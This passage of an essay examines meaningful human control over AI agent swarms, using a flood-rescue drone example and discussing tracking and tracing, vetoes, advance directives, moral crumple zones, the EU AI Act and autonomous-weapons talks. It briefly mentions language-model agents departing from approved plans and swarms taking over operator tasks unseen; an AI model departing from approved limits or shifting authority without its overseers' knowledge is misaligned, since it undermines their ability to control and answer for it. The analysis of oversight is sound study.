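| A dam upstream may fail at six o'clock | The streets below it move to the front |
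| The coordinator gives the same instruction in different words | Nothing changes |

The last row matters as much as the others. In the HIVE battles, changing one word of the player's advice could change the outcome, so the plans depended partly on something other than the player's reasons.

If the orders leave the care home until last, responsibility depends on who knew what. The coordinator is responsible if she knew that the cameras couldn't see through roofs and forgot to mention the home, but the manufacturer is responsible if it hid this weakness from her. If her managers put her in charge without training, much of the responsibility is theirs.

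In the hardest case, each person has only half of what tracing requires. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the flood, the developers might know that roofs block the cameras, while the coordinator accepts responsibility for the search but believes that "clear" means nobody is there. Telling her about the roofs would give her both halves.

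A lead agent makes such gaps more likely because it can make a choice that no person knows about. Nobody in the rescue service decided to use body heat as a proxy for helplessness. If the lead agent reports only the search order, the coordinator can explain why she followed it but not why the care home was last. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which a manager rejects a job applicant on the advice of a biased program whose reasoning he can't see, so that he is in effect only passing on the program's decision.

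### A veto that nobody can use

The service might try to solve this by letting the coordinator veto any order. If each of the 200 drones gets a new order every ten minutes, one arrives every three seconds on average. With 30 seconds to object to each, she will have about ten waiting on her screen at any time, each showing only a drone number and a section number.

This veto doesn't help with tracking, because she can't tell which assignments conflict with her reasons. Her response would be the same whether the care home was full or empty. The veto doesn't help with tracing either, because she doesn't understand what she is letting through and so can't properly answer for it. Other people, such as planners who tested the search rules and took responsibility for them, might still meet both conditions. But then the control comes from their work, and the veto adds nothing to it.

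She could make much better use of one question about an important decision. The lead agent might propose to leave the eastern district until the evening, show her which buildings the cameras can't see into, and give her ten minutes to reply. That would also keep the number of decisions manageable for one person.

### Four properties to design for

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. The 13 researchers, from fields such as engineering, philosophy and design, developed the properties through discussion and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring. They didn't test whether systems with these properties work better. The flood examples in the table show how the properties could apply to a group of agents.

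| Property | What it requires | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain | People define where the system can operate and where it ought to | The drones may look for people in houses but may not record what else is inside |
| Compatible representations | People and agents understand the task and each other's limits in compatible ways | "Clear" means the same to the lead agent and the coordinator |
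| Responsibility matched to ability and authority | People are responsible only for what they are able and allowed to control | The coordinator answers for the priorities, but not for a hidden fault in the cameras |
| Explicit links between actions and people | People can find the human decisions behind any outcome, and those who made them knew they were responsible | The log shows who approved body heat as a measure of need |

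The third property is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The coordinator with the veto has the authority to reject any assignment but can't assess 20 a minute, so her authority exceeds her ability. If the service also holds her responsible for each one, it is asking for something she can't do. It can give her more time and information, or reduce her responsibility, in which case somebody else has to take it on.

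The fourth property has a backward and a forward link. The backward link traces an outcome to the decisions that caused it. This is difficult in a group of agents, since even the best published tool for finding the step that caused a failure is wrong at least half the time. The forward link is easier to check. Before the drones take off, the service can ask who approved each important rule and whether that person knows they will have to answer for it.

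The first property will never be completely precise. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries of a moral domain to stay blurred, partly because people disagree about morality. They want people, rather than the AI, to decide when a system should go beyond those boundaries.

### When the reasons don't settle the choice

Kozlovski argues that both conditions face a problem because the relevant reasons often don't single out one best action. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

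Rescue work also involves such choices. Suppose one boat can reach either a family with a baby on a solid roof or an elderly couple in a house where the water is slowly rising. The coordinator may find good reasons for each and no common scale on which to compare them. Someone still has to choose, but if the lead agent does, tracking provides no standard for judging its choice. Tracing is also difficult, because no one can use those reasons to fully explain to one household why the other was rescued first.

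In Kozlovski's view, later versions of the theory don't solve this. One says systems should respond only to good reasons and ignore a user's bad motives, but the reasons for helping either family are good. Another limits the system to a defined moral domain, but hard choices also arise within that domain. A third ranks reasons by how close they are to the immediate action, so that a general aim such as safety overrides a driver's momentary wish to take the wheel. That ranking doesn't help when both options serve the same general aim.

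Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but describes one possible approach, from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang argues that people facing such a choice can commit themselves to one option and so create a new reason for it. If so, these may be the decisions most worth reserving for people, even when they know no more than the agents. However, commitment seems a more convincing way to choose one's own career than to decide which strangers to rescue first. The families might think it fairer if the service had announced in advance that it would draw lots.

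### What operators can see and contest

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applies these ideas to people who work with drone swarms in disasters. The report comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops such swarms for the military and emergency services. It reviews selected literature and includes no experiment, so it can show how control might fail but not how often it does. Longo concludes that meaningful control takes more than a person in the loop. It depends on what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, whether operators can contest and override its decisions, and how their organisation judges those decisions afterwards.

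Remote triage, which means deciding from the air who needs help first, shows how these conditions depend on each other. In one study that Longo cites, a drone's estimates of people's heart rates had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute, and the method failed in a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the results. If the screen shows only a category and a single confidence score for each casualty, the operator can't see any of this. The log then records that she approved the category but not how uncertain it was, so a later inquiry will probably blame her. People the drones couldn't detect may also be left out of the official account of the disaster.

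Longo wants to change the screen, the log, and the public reports, because improving one wouldn't make up for flaws in the others. The screen should show uncertainty, and the log should record the reasons available at the time, not only the approvals. Public reports should state what the drones couldn't see, since counting only the people they found leaves out others under the rubble.

Operators also need to know what they are in charge of. STEADFAST is studying swarms that estimate an operator's mental workload from bodily signals and take over tasks when she seems overloaded. If she can't see when this happens or why, her authority changes without her knowing, possibly at the worst moment.

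None of this requires a person to direct every drone. In Longo's account, people should control the purpose of the mission, its limits, the classifications that matter morally and the rules for when to involve a person. They should also be able to intervene where that is feasible, and review what happened. Longo suggests dividing responsibility by role:

- **Interface engineers** answer for showing uncertainty faithfully.
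- **Operators** answer for monitoring the swarm and deciding when to intervene.
- **The mission commander** answers for the objectives and the acceptable risks.
- **The organisation** answers for training and procedures.

A clear division is better than a vague one, but it could reproduce the problem of the half-informed developers and coordinator. All four could do their own jobs well while nobody noticed that the cameras were useless for the commander's main objective. Somebody has to be responsible for checking that the parts work together.

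Longo also wants the people affected to be able to contest decisions. Residents stranded on their roofs can't realistically contest search priorities during the operation, so they would need a say when the service writes its rules and when it reviews the operation afterward.

### Deciding in advance

When people can't decide quickly enough during an operation, they may be able to decide beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons and other systems. These are modeled on medical directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. They are meant for systems that act too fast or too slowly for a person to follow, and for swarms in which too much happens at once.

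A commander would rehearse the operation in simulations with legal, technical and operational experts. They would slow down fast events, speed up slow ones, and run a swarm through many risks to see how it behaves. A directive would then set out what the system can do, the conditions it needs, and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's goals and acceptable risks, who is responsible for what, and what records the system must keep.

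One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a robot that searches tunnels for trapped miners. If it has no radio contact underground, nobody can approve its actions at the time, so people can only make decisions about them beforehand.

A well-prepared directive may satisfy tracing better than a hurried approval, because the commander has had time to learn what the system does. Tracking is harder to satisfy, because the commander has to anticipate which reasons will matter. If ten yes-or-no facts affect the right decision, there are 1,024 combinations. A team that rehearsed 50 of them would cover about 5 percent and have to rely on general rules for the rest.

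Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition. But Devitt argues that designers can limit what a machine does, and that a machine can't change its mind about the agreement or depart from the actions that people authorised. That may be true of a simple robot, but users of language-model agents often report that the agents departed from an approved plan, so software has to enforce the important limits on these agents.

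People can decide in advance instead of in the moment if they have foreseen the situation and can enforce their decision, such as by keeping drones out of a helicopter's airspace. An advance decision isn't a full substitute when new facts change what matters, as when the coordinator hears about the dam.

Commanders should state in a directive when it stops applying and what the agents must do then. Above ground, the drones can hover or land and ask for instructions. In the tunnel, the robot can't ask, and a miner might die if it stops, so the commander also has to decide in advance when the robot should carry on. Devitt points out that commanders are responsible for what a system fails to do as well as what it does. An unmanned ship that passes a vessel in distress needs an instruction about whether to help.

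### Two objections to human oversight

Even well-intended oversight can harm the person who provides it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a complicated system fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. The coordinator with 20 assignments a minute is in this position. Longo adds that remote operators can suffer from guilt even when they have broken no rule, because they watch victims up close and can't help them.

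Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that Elish's objection applies only to oversight in name. The third property proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues rules out blaming someone for what she couldn't control. This is a good reply in theory, but after an accident an organisation still has an incentive to blame the person formally in control. The coordinator is better protected if the log shows what she could see and how many decisions she faced, and if she can refuse an impossible workload without being punished. Longo also recommends that inquiries distinguish between operators who were overloaded or lacked the necessary skill, those who knowingly broke a rule, and those who reasonably disagreed with it. The first group needs better working conditions or training, and the third may have found a fault in the rule.

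Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that requirements for human oversight can make bad systems look acceptable. Suppose a drone system misses a third of casualties, and a rescue service buys it anyway because an operator will confirm every result. The operator can reject false detections, but she can't catch the missed casualties because they never appear on her screen. Her presence makes the purchase easier to defend, even though the system still misses as many people. As Longo notes, Green also warned that such requirements may encourage people to approve results automatically and may shift responsibility from institutions to front-line staff.

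Green proposed that public agencies should first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Under his proposal, the public should then be able to review and approve their case. This fits with tracking, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system demonstrably respond to human reasons. But "meaningful human control" could become a reassuring label. Longo warns that logs and reviews may demonstrate control only on paper. A buyer should ask how often overseers changed a decision for the better and how many planted errors they found.

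### When control makes results worse

Human control sometimes lowers performance on average, and it isn't obvious when that price is worth paying. Suppose 90 people are trapped outdoors and 10 are in the care home. These invented figures compare three ways to run the search:

| Who sets the priorities and the orders | Rescued outdoors | Rescued from the home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents set both | 86 | 4 | 90 |
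| The coordinator sets the priorities and approves every order | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| The coordinator sets the priorities and agents give the orders | 84 | 9 | 93 |

The second arrangement saved two fewer people in total than the first. But the coordinator was trying to help the people who couldn't help themselves, and she saved twice as many of them. Whether that justifies the lower total is a moral question about the goal, and anyone who compares the arrangements only by total rescues has already assumed that it doesn't.

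The third arrangement keeps her priorities and does better for both groups. Five more people die when she approves every order than under this arrangement. Tracing requires that a person can answer for the outcome, but it doesn't require her to approve each order. She can answer for the priorities, and the planners who tested the system can answer for how it carries them out. The families of the five would have a reasonable complaint against a service that insisted on approvals anyway.

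The choice is harder if every arrangement that leaves somebody answerable leads to more deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show that good results don't make a system controlled, but this doesn't establish how much control is worth. In a rescue, the people who would benefit from having someone answerable for the outcome would also have a lower chance of survival. Most of them would probably prefer the better chance, as long as they could accept the rescue's priorities.

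Weapons are different because the people they might kill gain nothing from their efficiency and never agreed to the risk. The belief that only a person should decide to kill also matters for weapons, whatever the results. Armies already accept rules that make them less effective, such as the ban on attacking civilians, so a requirement isn't unreasonable just because it lowers military performance.

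People also defend burdensome human control as insurance against a rare disaster that average results don't reflect. This is a claim about results, so it needs evidence, especially since supervisors may lose the skills they would need in such an emergency.

### What the law requires and leaves open

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which partly answers Elish's concern.

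Under the original timetable, these rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A rescue service should therefore check which timetable is in force before relying on any of these dates.

Longo notes that the Act treats AI for emergency dispatch and patient triage as high-risk. A swarm that decides where to send rescuers could well be high-risk too, while one that only maps the flood might not be. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it could cover drones used in a flood but not the same drones used in a war.

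A veto that gives the overseer 30 seconds and no useful information would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. But the article is written for a single AI system, and it doesn't specify whether 200 drones and a lead agent count as one system or 201. If providers assess each agent separately, they can miss failures that arise from interactions between agents. The article also doesn't specify how many overseers a group needs, or who is responsible when agents from several companies start working together. It does require that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, so an advance directive alone probably wouldn't be enough for such a system.

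International rules on autonomous weapons are at a much earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing such rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) stresses that the convention's 128 member states couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Three days before the decision, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states, in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

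Even if the final text includes that phrase, it will have to specify what counts as one decision. A commander who launches 200 weapons that divide the targets among themselves has made one decision, but the weapons may carry out 200 attacks. On Asaro's view, a person must decide on each of those attacks shortly before it happens, whereas on Roorda's, one properly prepared launch could be enough.
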